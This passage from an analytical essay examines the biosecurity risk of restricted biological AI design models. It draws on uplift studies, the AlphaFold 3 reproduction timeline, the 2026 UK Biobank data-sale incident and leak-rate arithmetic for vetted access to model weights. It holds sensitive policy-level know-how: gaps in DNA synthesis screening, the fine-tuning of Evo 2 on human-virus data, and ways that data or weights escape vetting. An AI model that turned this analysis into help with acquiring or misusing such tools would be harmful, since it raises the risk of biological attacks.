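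The strongest evidence since then that the models have improved comes from Evo and Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Scientists used them to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The scientists built and tested the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Chan and colleagues see this as an important step from designing separate components to designing whole biological systems.

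The phage work was still a long way from designing a human pathogen. The scientists started from a small, well-understood phage, and later work found that the viable genomes Evo 2 generated were close to known natural sequences. Chan and colleagues say that no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed in the laboratory that it works.

The main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. In 2025, the US National Academies concluded that models at the time could not reliably predict how transmissible a virus would be, or design a new one, largely because the necessary training data did not exist, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that large biological models still struggled with cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of mutations in viruses. The experts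 consulted for the scan described the period as one of refinement, not fundamental change.

Average performance may be the wrong thing to measure, though. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes between tools that help less skilled people do known things and tools that advance the scientific frontier, which could make deadlier attacks possible. A model of the second kind could be mediocre at almost every task and still be dangerous because it does one well. NTI also found that purpose-built tools continue to outperform large general ones on specific tasks, so the model to worry about may be small and specialized. Regulators could easily miss it if they looked only for models that took a lot of computing power to train.

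Most restricted biological models today therefore probably have no harmful capabilities that open tools lack. That could change quite suddenly for a particular model if a laboratory collected the right data.

### Laboratory skill as a bottleneck

To harm anyone with a design, a person has to make the agent, grow it, check that it works and release it. Peppin and colleagues argued that nearly everyone would fail at this, because it takes equipment, materials, money and hands-on skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. They cited scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme, who had state support and still found it very hard to produce a new strain of bacteria. On this view, only governments and highly skilled groups could use a biological design model to cause harm.

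Researchers have tested this bottleneck several times since 2023, but nearly always with chatbots. In the early studies, people played attackers and only wrote plans. RAND gave all 45 of its participants internet access and some of them a chatbot as well, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant effect.

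In the most relevant recent study, a randomised laboratory trial, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling parts of a virology workflow. Those who could use chatbots from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing the tasks than those who could not, though they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

Chatbots help far more with work done on a computer. In a 2026 study, novices attempted eight groups of biosecurity-related tasks that did not involve laboratory work, and those with a chatbot were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. On a test of troubleshooting virology lab work, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%.

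| Study | Type of AI | Who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND planning exercise | Chatbot | 45 people with varied expertise | No significant effect on the viability of plans |
| OpenAI planning study | Chatbot | 50 biology PhDs, 50 undergraduates | No significant effect on accuracy |
| Randomised laboratory trial | Chatbots from mid-2025 | 153 participants | No significant effect on completing tasks; modest gains on intermediate steps |
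| Eight groups of computer tasks, 2026 | Chatbots | Novices | 4.16 times more accurate than with the internet alone |
| Virology troubleshooting test | Chatbots | Nobody; the model answered alone | 43.8%, against 22.1% for specialists |
| Phage genomes | Design models (Evo and Evo 2) | Specialists | 16 viable phages |

Researchers disagree sharply about the chatbot evidence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people exaggerate the importance of unwritten laboratory skill, and that chatbots can already guide a motivated user through difficult work. The laboratory trial is evidence against their view. It measured what novices managed to do in the laboratory, which is stronger evidence than the quality of a chatbot's instructions, but the chatbots it tested are now more than a year old. The *International AI Safety Report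 2026* concludes that AI systems seem to help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone does, and that larger studies need to confirm this.

Neither side's evidence reveals much about leaked design models. The novices in the laboratory trial would probably not have known what to do with the weights of a protein model. The person most likely to benefit from such a leak already has bench skills and works in a good laboratory, but lacks a design. The novices' failure therefore does little to show that a leaked design model is harmless, nor does a chatbot's high score on a virology test show that one is dangerous. The phage work is more relevant because specialists turned a model's designs into working viruses, but it did not measure how much faster or better they were with the model than without it.

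Chan and colleagues expect the benefit to vary with the user. Experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed and breadth, because they already have basic competence. A state programme may gain proportionally less than a novice, but a small improvement could matter more because the programme has the staff, data and equipment to exploit it.

Peppin and colleagues cite a rough estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make a dangerous agent. This makes a leak much less dangerous than it would be if anyone could use the model, but there is still a reason to vet. Suppose a hundred approved laboratories have 500 such people between them. A public leak could then increase the number of capable people with a copy up to 60-fold. Almost none of them would want to misuse it, but the developer would have vetted only the first 500.

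The barrier posed by a lack of skill may be getting weaker. Researchers at RAND note that biological tools generally take specialised expertise to operate, but that agents built on chatbots could let people with little expertise use them. They examined how well seven such agents chose the right tool for a task, and studied the use of two tools, including ESM3, in more detail. Robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a chatbot wrote scripts that successfully directed a robot to assemble pieces of DNA.

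Another obstacle, which has little to do with skill, is that most people who want a long piece of DNA have to order it from a company, and many companies screen their orders. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point between a digital design and a physical one. They warn that screening based on resemblance to known hazards will be less reliable for new designs, so this obstacle may be weakest where a design model adds most.

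### Lead time and the case of AlphaFold 3

The lead time, T, runs from when the developer has a working model until someone else releases one that anyone can download and that does the same harmful job about as well. If the developer's model leaks partway through, strangers gain only the time that remains.

AlphaFold 3 is a good case for measuring how much a leak would add, because several groups set out to reproduce the model while its developer was withholding the weights. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They offered a free web server for noncommercial use but released neither the code nor the weights. After many scientists complained, Google DeepMind promised to make the model available to academics within six months, and on 11 November it did. By then two other groups had already released downloadable models of the same kind,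 and a third followed within days.

| Event | Date | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 paper and web server | 8 May 2024 | None |
| HelixFold3, from the Chinese company Baidu | End of August 2024 | About 16 weeks |
| Chai-1, from the American start-up Chai Discovery | 9 September 2024 | About 18 weeks |
| AlphaFold 3 weights for academics | 11 November 2024 | About 27 weeks |
| Boltz-1, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Mid-November 2024 | About 27 weeks |

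HelixFold3 and Chai-1 were first released under noncommercial licences, while MIT released Boltz-1 for commercial use as well. These terms matter to a drug company, but a malicious user would ignore them. For security purposes, the lead ended after about four months, when the first adequate copy could be downloaded.

The copies were about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. The common benchmark PoseBusters tests how well a model predicts where a small molecule attaches to a protein. A prediction succeeds if it is within 0.2 nanometres of the position found by experiment. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Baidu called HelixFold3 comparable to AlphaFold 3 on common types of molecule, and the MIT team claimed that Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

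These were the developers' own claims, and a model can match another on one benchmark and trail it on others. FoldBench, a broader comparison from 2025, still found AlphaFold 3 the most accurate on a majority of tasks. So AlphaFold 3 kept some of its lead after September 2024, but by then most of what a stranger could have gained from the original weights was available without them.

A copy leaked in June 2024 would have put outsiders about three months ahead of what was public, but one leaked by a university in late November would have gained them very little, because anyone could already download the nearest substitutes. Google DeepMind was still vetting applicants for the weights, though it also had a commercial reason to control who used them.

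Four months is probably near the short end for a restricted model. *Nature* received the manuscript in December 2023, so Google DeepMind had a working model at least eight months before Chai-1 appeared, and an early leak from inside the company would have mattered for longer. The paper also gave competitors a detailed method to follow. Rich companies are drawn to a model that could help develop new drugs, whereas few groups have a reason to copy a model of dangerous viruses.

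Other trends also shorten a developer's lead. Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing power and open data. Most of the 57 finalists in the Global Risk Index had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment, so even a state-of-the-art tool soon competes with newer ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, writes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may eventually be able to approximate restricted tools by combining public literature and software. If so, a developer could lose its lead even if no one sets out to copy its model.

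### Models trained on unpublished data

The groups that reproduced AlphaFold 3 did not have to repeat the experiments behind it, because the AlphaFold models learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which biologists had deposited about 200,000 protein structures over several decades. Anyone with the published method, enough computing power and good engineers could start from the same data.

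Databases contain millions of viral sequences, but researchers have measured how well the virus infects cells or evades immunity for only a few of them, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models*. These measurements are slow and expensive, and Peppin and colleagues note that many of the limited datasets are proprietary.

If a laboratory trains a model on thousands of its own experimental measurements and keeps the data private, a competitor that has only the published paper must run the experiments itself to catch up. That takes staff, permits, suitable facilities and perhaps years. This supports Carter and Butchello's decision to count new experimental data towards a higher risk level.

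Scarce data keeps most biological models too weak to be dangerous, as the National Academies' report found, but it would also give an unusually capable model a long lead. A leak of that model would be worse than AlphaFold 3's history suggests, because the public might otherwise have waited years for an equivalent.

A lead based on data can still end early. The developer may publish the data, perhaps because a journal or funder requires it, or someone may leak them. A government may fund a similar dataset for vaccine research. Competitors may find a substitute, such as a larger model that needs fewer measurements, although NTI's finding that large models still generalise poorly suggests this is not yet easy. The National Academies' report treats new datasets as the earliest sign of a coming AI capability, and a developer could use them to estimate its remaining lead. If nobody else is collecting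 the relevant measurements, an equivalent model is probably not close.

### How a leak can speed up successors

The ability to modify leaked weights matters most when the model was trained on private data. Its weights retain some of what it learned from unpublished measurements, so anyone who trains it further gets part of the benefit of those experiments without having to run them.

Evo 2 gives some idea of how much further training can achieve. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the published model on data of that kind, and it gained a modest ability at a task the omission should have made difficult. Evo 2 was open, but someone with leaked weights could do the same. Because the gain was modest and the researchers still needed suitable data, further training does not fully overcome the scarcity of such data.

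The holder of a leaked copy can also use it to generate a large number of predictions and train a new model to imitate them. This may transfer part of what the original learned without access to the original training data. Google DeepMind evidently takes this possibility seriously, because its terms forbid using AlphaFold 3's output to train similar models. Someone with hosted access could also break such a rule, but only within the host's query limits, whereas the holder of a leaked copy can run it as often as their hardware allows.

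A leak can still matter after a restricted model's lead time is over, because somebody may have used the leaked copy to build a stronger model. Suppose a model has a lead of 24 months and leaks after six. If people only use the leaked copy as it is, the public gets the capability 18 months early, since an open equivalent would have existed by month 24 anyway. But if somebody uses the copy to build a stronger model that appears in month 30 instead of month 40, the leak also brings that later capability forward by ten months. A developer that counts only the 18 months would underestimate the leak's effect, most of all for a model trained on data that nobody else has.

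## How often vetted users leak what they were given

A developer needs to know how likely a leak is, as well as how bad it would be. The leak rate, p, can't be estimated from the LLaMA leak, but genomic data have a longer record. UK Biobank has let vetted researchers use its data since 2012, and more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries had used it by early 2026, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial from BMJ Group. Later that year, UK Biobank published a long account of how some of the data ended up for sale.

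### Four ways for a file to get out

Restricted files can leak from a vetted access scheme through carelessness, deliberate breach, use of someone else's account, or theft. A careless researcher publishes a file by mistake or leaves it where strangers can reach it. In a deliberate breach, an approved researcher sells the file or passes it on. An unapproved person may also log in with an approved user's account, with or without that user's consent. A thief breaks into an approved institution's computers or steals a laptop.

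An identity check confirms who applicants are and where they work. It is good at stopping impostors, but they are only a small part of the problem.

| Way of leaking | Who causes it | What an identity check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An approved researcher who means no harm | Nothing, because the researcher is genuine |
| Deliberate breach | An approved researcher who breaks the agreement on purpose | Stop impostors and perhaps people with a known record, but not genuine researchers who hide their intentions or change their minds |
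| Borrowed account | Someone without approval who uses an approved person's login | Very little, unless the host repeats the check at every login |
| Theft | An outsider | Nothing, because the outcome depends on the institution's security |

Carter and Butchello propose reviewing the applicant's project for the most dangerous models. This gives a developer a better chance of catching someone with bad intentions, because a fake project is harder to document than a job, but it doesn't reduce the risk of leaks through carelessness or theft.

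Vetting also turns away people who could otherwise get the file just by asking, a benefit that never shows up in a record of leaks. Some of those people will know someone with an account, though.

### The sale listings of April 2026

UK Biobank requires an institution to have a track record of health research and not to be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's affiliation and background and run every name through sanctions software. The institution signs a contract that forbids it to share or sell the data. Each year it confirms that it is keeping to the contract and has registered everyone with access. UK Biobank (2026) published these details in June in a report by an Oversight Committee of trustees and outside advisers.

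On 14 April 2026, someone who asked to remain anonymous, apparently a researcher in China, emailed UK Biobank to say its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could already download. Three offered the records of individual participants, without names or addresses.

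One seller advertised health records for all 500,000 UK Biobank participants. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, got screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The researcher in charge reported that a postgraduate not registered on the project had logged in to UK Biobank's platform with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and put them up for sale. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where the researcher in charge reported that a temporary employee had done much the same.

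The remaining listing is still partly unexplained. A screenshot in it showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when that hospital contacted the seller to investigate, it saw a dataset from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and a collaborating hospital, and may reconsider when its investigation ends.

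On 25 April another anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers data analysis and training, of using participants' data without permission. UK Biobank could not tie the informant's sample to any project with certainty, but it traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

Neither the postgraduate nor the temporary employee had gone through UK Biobank's vetting. But both worked at approved hospitals and would quite possibly have passed if someone had registered them, so a stricter identity check for applicants would probably not have prevented either leak. Registration would at least have put their own names in the platform's logs.

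The committee did not establish whether the account holders had lent their passwords or lost control of them. This matters for the leak rate, because lending a password is a breach by a vetted user and having one stolen may not be. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, expressed shock at this part of the story and asked whether anyone still casually shares login details. People in busy laboratories probably still do.

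### How the data left a platform that blocked downloads

Until 2024, UK Biobank sent approved researchers copies of most of its data. It then moved nearly all researchers to its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service for analysing the data in place. Engineers marked the original files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their own results, because journals require them to publish statistics and other findings.

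UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings altered participants' records and exported them as if they were results. UK Biobank had rules against this and reminded researchers of them in training. But the platform had no output check, so nobody inspected files before they left. Anyone willing to disguise a file could take data out much as they could with the download system that the platform had replaced.

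A developer could easily make the same mistake with a model. If approved researchers can fine-tune the weights on a host's machines and take away their results, those results could include a fine-tuned copy of the model. The copy would contain most of what the developer wanted to protect, and the researchers would not have to disguise it.

UK Biobank was already paying an outside company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data, and had other controls for the same purpose, but none of them detected any of the listings. The independent risk expert the committee appointed concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales without the tip-off. The company that runs the platform looks for suspicious activity, such as unusual downloads, but raises the alarm only after it has happened. In June, UK Biobank was still checking its logs back to mid-2024 and warned that they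 might be incomplete.

Nobody had broken into UK Biobank's systems, and UK Biobank asked the news outlets that called the incident a hack to correct their articles. The case therefore provides evidence about borrowed accounts and deliberate misuse, but almost none about theft.

### What UK Biobank did next

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April, and Alibaba removed them with help from the British and Chinese governments. In *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data*, Murray (2026), the minister responsible, told the House of Commons on 23 April that the charity had cut off the three institutions it had identified as sources. It also closed the platform to everyone else at the government's request. That day it emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them, and analyses still running were stopped.

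The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank (2026) accepted them all. Four deal directly with leaks by researchers. Under these, UK Biobank is to stop participants' records from leaving the platform, get rid of copies that researchers downloaded earlier, review how it approves and monitors people, and set up its own security team. The other five call for faster reports to the board, faster contact with participants, an outside review of UK Biobank's own systems, research into re-identification, and a reassessment of how much risk the board will accept.

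UK Biobank had also tightened its rules on publishing code. Since 30 April, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run new files through an audit tool before posting them on GitHub. Researchers must also register any public code accounts they hold.

UK Biobank told researchers in April that the platform would probably be back in early May, but reopening has taken much longer. Over the summer, Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would return in phases from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first, and only people and institutions that had met all their obligations would get access. Researchers commenting below the announcement were still locked out in mid-September.

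SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that outside experts have since judged the platform secure and that UK Biobank is waiting for approval from the government bodies that supply health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a staged reopening on 16 December, eight months after the tip-off.

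### Whether the leak was contained

The committee judged that UK Biobank had contained the incident rapidly. Its reasons were that the data carried no names, nobody had confirmed a sale, and strangers were unlikely to identify anyone. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, went further and told the Science Media Centre that swift action had prevented any data from being sold.

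The evidence that nobody bought the data is fairly weak. Murray's assurance rested on what Alibaba believed about purchases from the listings. But Xianyu cannot deliver data, so sellers have to send files another way, and several listings mentioned a cloud storage service. Alibaba might not see a deal that had moved off the site.

Sellers also gave data to people who asked. UK Biobank's contractor obtained participants' records from the listing that led to Tongji Hospital, and the researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang reviewed a dataset from another seller. Both were investigating, but a stranger who asked a week earlier might have gotten the same access.

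The committee acknowledged that it could verify little. It relied heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, and it did not know who the sellers were or why they had acted. The evidence of deletion at the Second Xiangya Hospital was a researcher's statement that the postgraduate had been required to delete everything. Tongji Hospital reported that it had inspected the temporary employee's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data. This is stronger evidence, but an inspection by the hospital that lost the data cannot rule out a copy the hospital didn't know about.

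The harshest criticism came from medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records. In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, the group complains that the committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day and spoke to no other staff. UK Biobank's general counsel served as the committee's secretary. The group also objects that the review's terms excluded more than 500 other occasions when participants' data had appeared online, a number it says UK Biobank has admitted.

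The report gives no figure for these uploads, though the committee discussed them and made a recommendation about the downloaded copies they came from. In a later reply, medConfidential (2026) claimed that "It has all leaked." This is hard to accept literally, because UK Biobank has never let researchers download its whole genome sequences, which take up petabytes, and nobody has shown that the full set has leaked.

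Luc Rocher, the Oxford privacy researcher who wrote the BMJ editorial with Morley, made a narrower point to the Science Media Centre. UK Biobank can audit the institutions that downloaded data, but Rocher said it is "too late already" for the files that are online. Other scientists defended the review. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses UK Biobank, praised the committee for looking beyond the immediate failure to the whole system of access.

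The committee reasonably argues that the three listings caused little harm. But the leak rate depends on whether any copies got out, and removing an advertisement quickly does not show that none did.

### Copies that outlast the project

The listings concerned data from the platform, which kept most of the data on UK Biobank's side. Older downloaded copies are a larger problem. Between 2012 and mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects downloaded data. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to hold it on condition that they deleted it when their projects ended.

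By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had expired had not confirmed that they had done so. Roughly 200 others had exemptions from the 2024 restriction on downloads, typically until the end of 2026. About 1,200 projects that had downloaded data under the old rules were still running in April, and the last will end in April 2027.

medConfidential concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. The arithmetic is right, if the 700 institutions are among the 1,500, but "never" goes too far. An institution may have deleted the files and forgotten the form, and UK Biobank now has a strong way to make it reply, because researchers cannot return to the platform until their institution complies. SC Media reports Collins as saying that most researchers have met the deletion requirements, while some remain barred because they have not removed data from their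 private code repositories.

These figures matter because the leak rate applies to anyone who still has a copy of the weights, including people whose approval has expired. Suppose a developer gives 100 new laboratories a one-year approval every year, and half of them fail to delete the weights when it ends. In the fifth year, the developer has 100 current users and 200 former users who could still leak the weights. If it counts only current users, it will underestimate the chance of a leak by a factor of three.

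Former users may also pose the greater risk. They no longer send reports, the student who downloaded the file may have left, and everyone still at the institution may have forgotten it is there.

### Accidental uploads

Most known leaks of UK Biobank data came from researchers who were trying to share the code behind their results, as scientific journals commonly ask them to do. Researchers usually publish this code on GitHub, and if participants' data is in the same folder, it is easy to upload both by mistake.

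Notebooks, which are documents that hold code together with its output, make this even easier. Many researchers write their analyses in them. As one reader pointed out in an online discussion of the leaks, a notebook may store a few rows of the data it has just displayed. A researcher who shares the notebook can publish participants' records without uploading a data file.

Rocher tracks the copyright takedown notices that UK Biobank sends to GitHub. Writing as Cynddl on the forum Hacker News on 23 April 2026, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, Rocher counted 110 notices covering 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. About a quarter of the files were genetic, and much of the rest was tables that could hold health records or participants' traits.

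UK Biobank often asked GitHub to remove particular files rather than whole repositories. Rocher also knew of about 30 repositories that anyone could still find elsewhere online after UK Biobank had asked GitHub to delete them.

These uploads show how leaks can be frequent even when vetting is strict. A researcher with a real job, a good project and no bad intentions will pass every check, and may then publish the data to meet a journal's requirements. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked in the field, said hardly anyone there seemed to understand how to keep data out of a code repository. That is one person's impression, but it fits with 170 developers having made the same mistake.

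### From counts to a leak rate

These counts give two crude rates. If all 170 developers were among the 22,000 researchers, about 0.8% of researchers, or one in 130, have uploaded data by accident. The three sale listings come to about 0.014%, or one listing per 7,300 researchers.

If the denominator is the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed in April, the rates fall to about 0.6% for carelessness and 0.01% for sale listings. Carelessness accounts for more than fifty times as many known leaks as sale listings do, whichever denominator is used. But neither figure is a leak rate for model weights, mostly for reasons to do with the counts themselves.

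The count of sales is probably too low, because UK Biobank learned of the listings by luck and a search can't find private sales. If UK Biobank hears about only one sale in ten, the crude rate of 0.014% would rise to 0.14%. Accidental uploads to GitHub are easier to discover because anyone can search the site, so their count may be closer to complete.

The count is also so small that, even if UK Biobank had found every sale, chance could easily have made it one or eight instead of three. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a rate between 0.003% and 0.04%.

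It is unclear who the 170 developers in Rocher's count of uploads were. Rocher believes that UK Biobank sends a takedown notice as a last resort, when it cannot identify the GitHub user, and that many of the users who receive one were probably never given access. Some may have received the data from a colleague or copied someone else's repository. If so, one careless researcher could account for several of the 170, and the true rate would be lower than 0.8%.

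The same practice could also mean that the true rate is higher. If UK Biobank recognises an approved researcher, it can ask that person to remove the file without a notice appearing in the tracker. The count may therefore miss the people who matter most for a leak rate among vetted users. This might explain part of the gap between Rocher's 197 repositories and the 500 or more incidents that medConfidential cites. If each of those 500 incidents had involved a different approved researcher, the rate would be 2.3%.

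The crude rates also cover an uncertain period, whereas p is annual. UK Biobank's standard contract lasts three years. If each of the 22,000 researchers held data for that long, the crude rates would fall to about 0.26% and 0.005% a year. But Rocher told the Science Media Centre that data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year alone. If most of the uploads are that recent, the annual rate could be close to 0.8%, or even higher because not all 22,000 researchers were still active.

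Even an exact rate for genomic data would not apply directly to models. Many uploads contained only part of the data, and a comparable fragment of a model's weights would usually be useless. Size also protects a large model from this kind of accident. GitHub blocks ordinary files over 100 MB, and the 80 GB model in the earlier example is 800 times that size. A small, specialised model would have less protection, and its user might publish a fine-tuned version alongside a paper without realising that the licence forbids it.

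Motives are harder to compare. The sellers on Xianyu apparently wanted money, and some of their likely customers were researchers who wanted data without applying for access. A restricted biological model could attract the same customers. It might also attract people who want to do harm, or a government willing to pay far more than a student expects to get for a table of health records. But researchers who know a model is dangerous should be more careful with it than with a file their whole field has used for years. These effects push the leak rate in opposite directions, and I would not assume they cancel out.

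Records from other vetted schemes would have their own weaknesses. NIH relies on self-reports, so a count of dbGaP violations would leave out any that researchers had not noticed or preferred to hide. Laboratories in the US select agent programme, which vets people who handle dangerous pathogens, can notice a missing vial if they keep a good inventory. Model developers cannot detect a copied file this way, because the original stays in place.

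Until developers have their own records, 0.01% to 1% per user per year is a reasonable starting range for the leak rate. It covers both crude rates and leaves some room for undetected leaks, though the true rate could lie outside it. The lower end is hard to justify for download access, because a researcher with a copy can leak it through any of the four routes and the developer may never find out.

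The rate also has to specify whether it applies to a person or a laboratory. If five people at an approved laboratory can access the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the laboratory's chance is about 0.5%. UK Biobank's experience suggests also counting anyone else in the building who can get hold of a password.

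## How many people can be given access

Even a trustworthy group of researchers becomes risky if it is large enough, because only one of them has to leak the weights. Suppose each user has the same leak rate, p, and no user's behaviour affects another's. Each user then keeps the weights safe for a year with probability 1 − p. For n users to keep them safe for t years, this has to happen nt times in a row, which has probability (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one public leak is whatever remains:

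1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

A developer can also set the highest chance of a leak it will tolerate, e, and calculate the largest number of users, n, that stays within that limit. The exact formula is n = ln(1 − e) / (t ln(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. When e and p are small, n is close to e/(pt). If a developer tolerates a 5% chance of a leak over five years and p is 0.001, it can approve about 0.05 / (0.001 × 5) = 10 users.

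The table shows the chance of at least one leak over five years for groups of three sizes, and the largest group size that keeps this chance at or below 5%.

| Leak rate per user per year, p | 10 users | 100 users | 1,000 users | Most users for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 102 |
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 1,025 |

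The record of genomic data suggested a leak rate between 0.01% and 1% per user per year, which covers the top three rows of the table. On that evidence, a developer could approve between one and about a hundred people. To approve a thousand, it would need users with a leak rate of 0.001% per year, a tenth of the lowest rate in that range.

These figures count individual users rather than laboratories. At five users per laboratory, ten users make up two laboratories, and a hundred laboratories have 500 users. If each user's annual chance of leaking the weights is p = 0.001, the chance of at least one leak among those 500 is 39% in the first year and 92% over five years.

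The 5% limit is also arbitrary. A developer that expected a leak to be catastrophic might tolerate at most a 0.1% chance of one, and could then approve only two people for five years, even at p = 0.0001.

### Fewer people or less time

In the formula, n and t appear only as a product, the number of user-years. Fifty users for one year carry the same risk as ten users for five years, and halving the time reduces the risk as much as halving the number of users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving access to weights only to people who need it and only for as long as they need it.

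Only leaks during the lead time do much damage, so a shorter lead time allows more users. With a lead time of one year instead of five, the limit at p = 0.001 rises from 10 users to 51.

But former users who kept a copy also add to the total. In the earlier example of 100 new laboratories a year, half of which fail to delete the weights, approved use over five years comes to 500 laboratory-years, but laboratories hold copies for 1,000. At a leak rate of 0.0001 per laboratory per year, the chance of a leak over the five years is 9.5%, about twice what the developer would calculate from its list of current users.

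Developers also have to count their own staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that they report roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, with a separate figure for people who can reach the weights. That figure would cover the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a developer could easily overlook.

### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

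Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used nearly the same mathematics to ask how long a conspiracy could stay secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that each conspirator had the same small chance each year of exposing the whole plot, deliberately or by accident.

To estimate that chance, Grimes used three real secrets that came out: PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then found the lowest leak rate consistent with that. The last column below shows the result of his formula for each rate.

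| Secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated p | Most people for a 5% chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 2,521 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 2,455 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 42 |

Grimes used the lowest rate to be as generous as possible to conspiracy theorists. A model developer has reason to assume a higher one, because if it planned for 2,521 users and the FBI rate turned out to be right, it would have approved sixty times as many people as it should have.

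Three days after the paper was published, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of its curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time. This is impossible because a secret that has been exposed stays exposed. Grimes acknowledged the mistake in *Correction* (2016). It affected only groups that shrink, so his results for groups of constant size still hold.

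A developer that expels half its users halves the rate at which new risk builds up, but does not change the chance that a user has already leaked the weights.

The formula also has an oddity that the correction didn't fix. It uses the probability that somebody leaks in a given year as if it were the average number of leaks, so the average can never exceed one a year. This makes almost no difference for a few hundred people, but it does for the 411,000 NASA staff whom Grimes counted as potential Moon-hoax conspirators. He found that exposure would be 95% likely after 3.68 years. Treating every person-year as a separate chance of a leak gives 1.8 years.

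Other critics thought the data were the bigger problem. In the same discussion, the commenter mjrobbins objected that three cases couldn't give a general leak rate when one result was more than fifty times the other two. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. Little Atoms described the model as "a standard probability curve with some improbable assumptions plugged into it." The formula for vetted access could be criticized in the same way, because its result is only as reliable as the leak rate a developer puts into it.

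*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, by the philosopher Hagen (2022), is the most thorough criticism of Grimes's estimates. Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, and nobody can add the ones that were kept to the sample, so his rates may be too high. But he also counted everyone who worked at the NSA as knowing about PRISM, which makes that rate too low. If only 1,000 people knew, the rate would be thirty times higher and the limit would fall from 2,521 people to 84. Hagen also objects that Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when Grimes thought the study became unethical, although officials had deceived the men since 1932.

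Hagen's other main objection, that a leak often fails to expose a secret, hardly applies to model weights. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was helping the NSA collect vast amounts of data, but little came of it. Snowden succeeded because he had proof. People don't have to trust whoever leaks model weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the file and see whether it works. Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough therefore fits weights better than conspiracies.

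Grimes's leak rates suit biological model weights much less well than his formula for how quickly the risk grows with the size of the group. The three secrets behind those rates all came out because somebody objected to what an institution was doing, whereas most known leaks of genomic data were accidents by researchers with nothing to expose. A developer can use the formula, but should look for other evidence to estimate p, the chance that any one person causes a leak in a given year.

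### How expected losses grow

The formula gives the chance of at least one leak. To decide how many users to approve, a developer also needs to know how much harm to expect, which differs between weights and data.

Suppose each leak of genomic data does a separate, limited amount of harm, D. With n users, the expected number of leaks in a year is np, so the expected loss is npD. Doubling the number of users doubles the expected loss.

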